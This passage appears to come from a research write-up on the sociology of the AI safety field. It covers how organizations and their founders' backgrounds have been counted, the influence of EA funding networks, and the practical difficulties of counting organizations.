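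The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists on LessWrong, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and in Dan Hendrycks's textbook. Universities still came out as central, even though such lists might favour the rationalist and EA networks. A reader suggested that universities may look central because some work organized by nonprofits appears academic. Training programmes such as MATS borrow mentors from universities, and their trainees may give their graduate school as their affiliation. The students agreed to check this explanation.

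### No other count of founders

No one appears to have published a count of founders' backgrounds across AI safety organizations. The closest attempts either describe the networks without counting or count something else.

Bak-Coleman examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. He wrote that, with a few exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, many of the members belong to an ecosystem that grew on EA money. The group is small enough to classify each member easily, which would replace "many" with a count. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography that found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the EA-rooted part of the field. Because the ethnography was about how people behave there, it provides little evidence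 of how large that part is.

Training programmes and incubators have some information about founders' backgrounds. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* includes several former participants who reported starting research organizations, but the survey covered what MATS had done for them rather than where they had come from. Catalyze Impact has described the founders of 11 new organizations individually. The founders of Wiser Human, in London, had worked in risk management and software engineering as well as AI safety. The founders an incubator selects can't represent the field, though data on them would show whether newer founders differ from the 2021 to 2023 group.

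The best list of organizations may come from MATS, which paid a contractor in the spring of 2026 to find every organization working on AI safety and estimate its headcount and spending. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describe several difficulties in counting. Because funders often become advisers or leaders of the groups they support, one man held senior positions at four organizations, and adding up team pages would have counted him four times. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles money for many projects, some of them unrelated to AI. Another charity puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI risk, and it is unclear how much of it to count. MATS was expected to publish the results later in the year. They would give a better total than McAleese's lists can, but someone would still have to look up who founded and first funded each organization.
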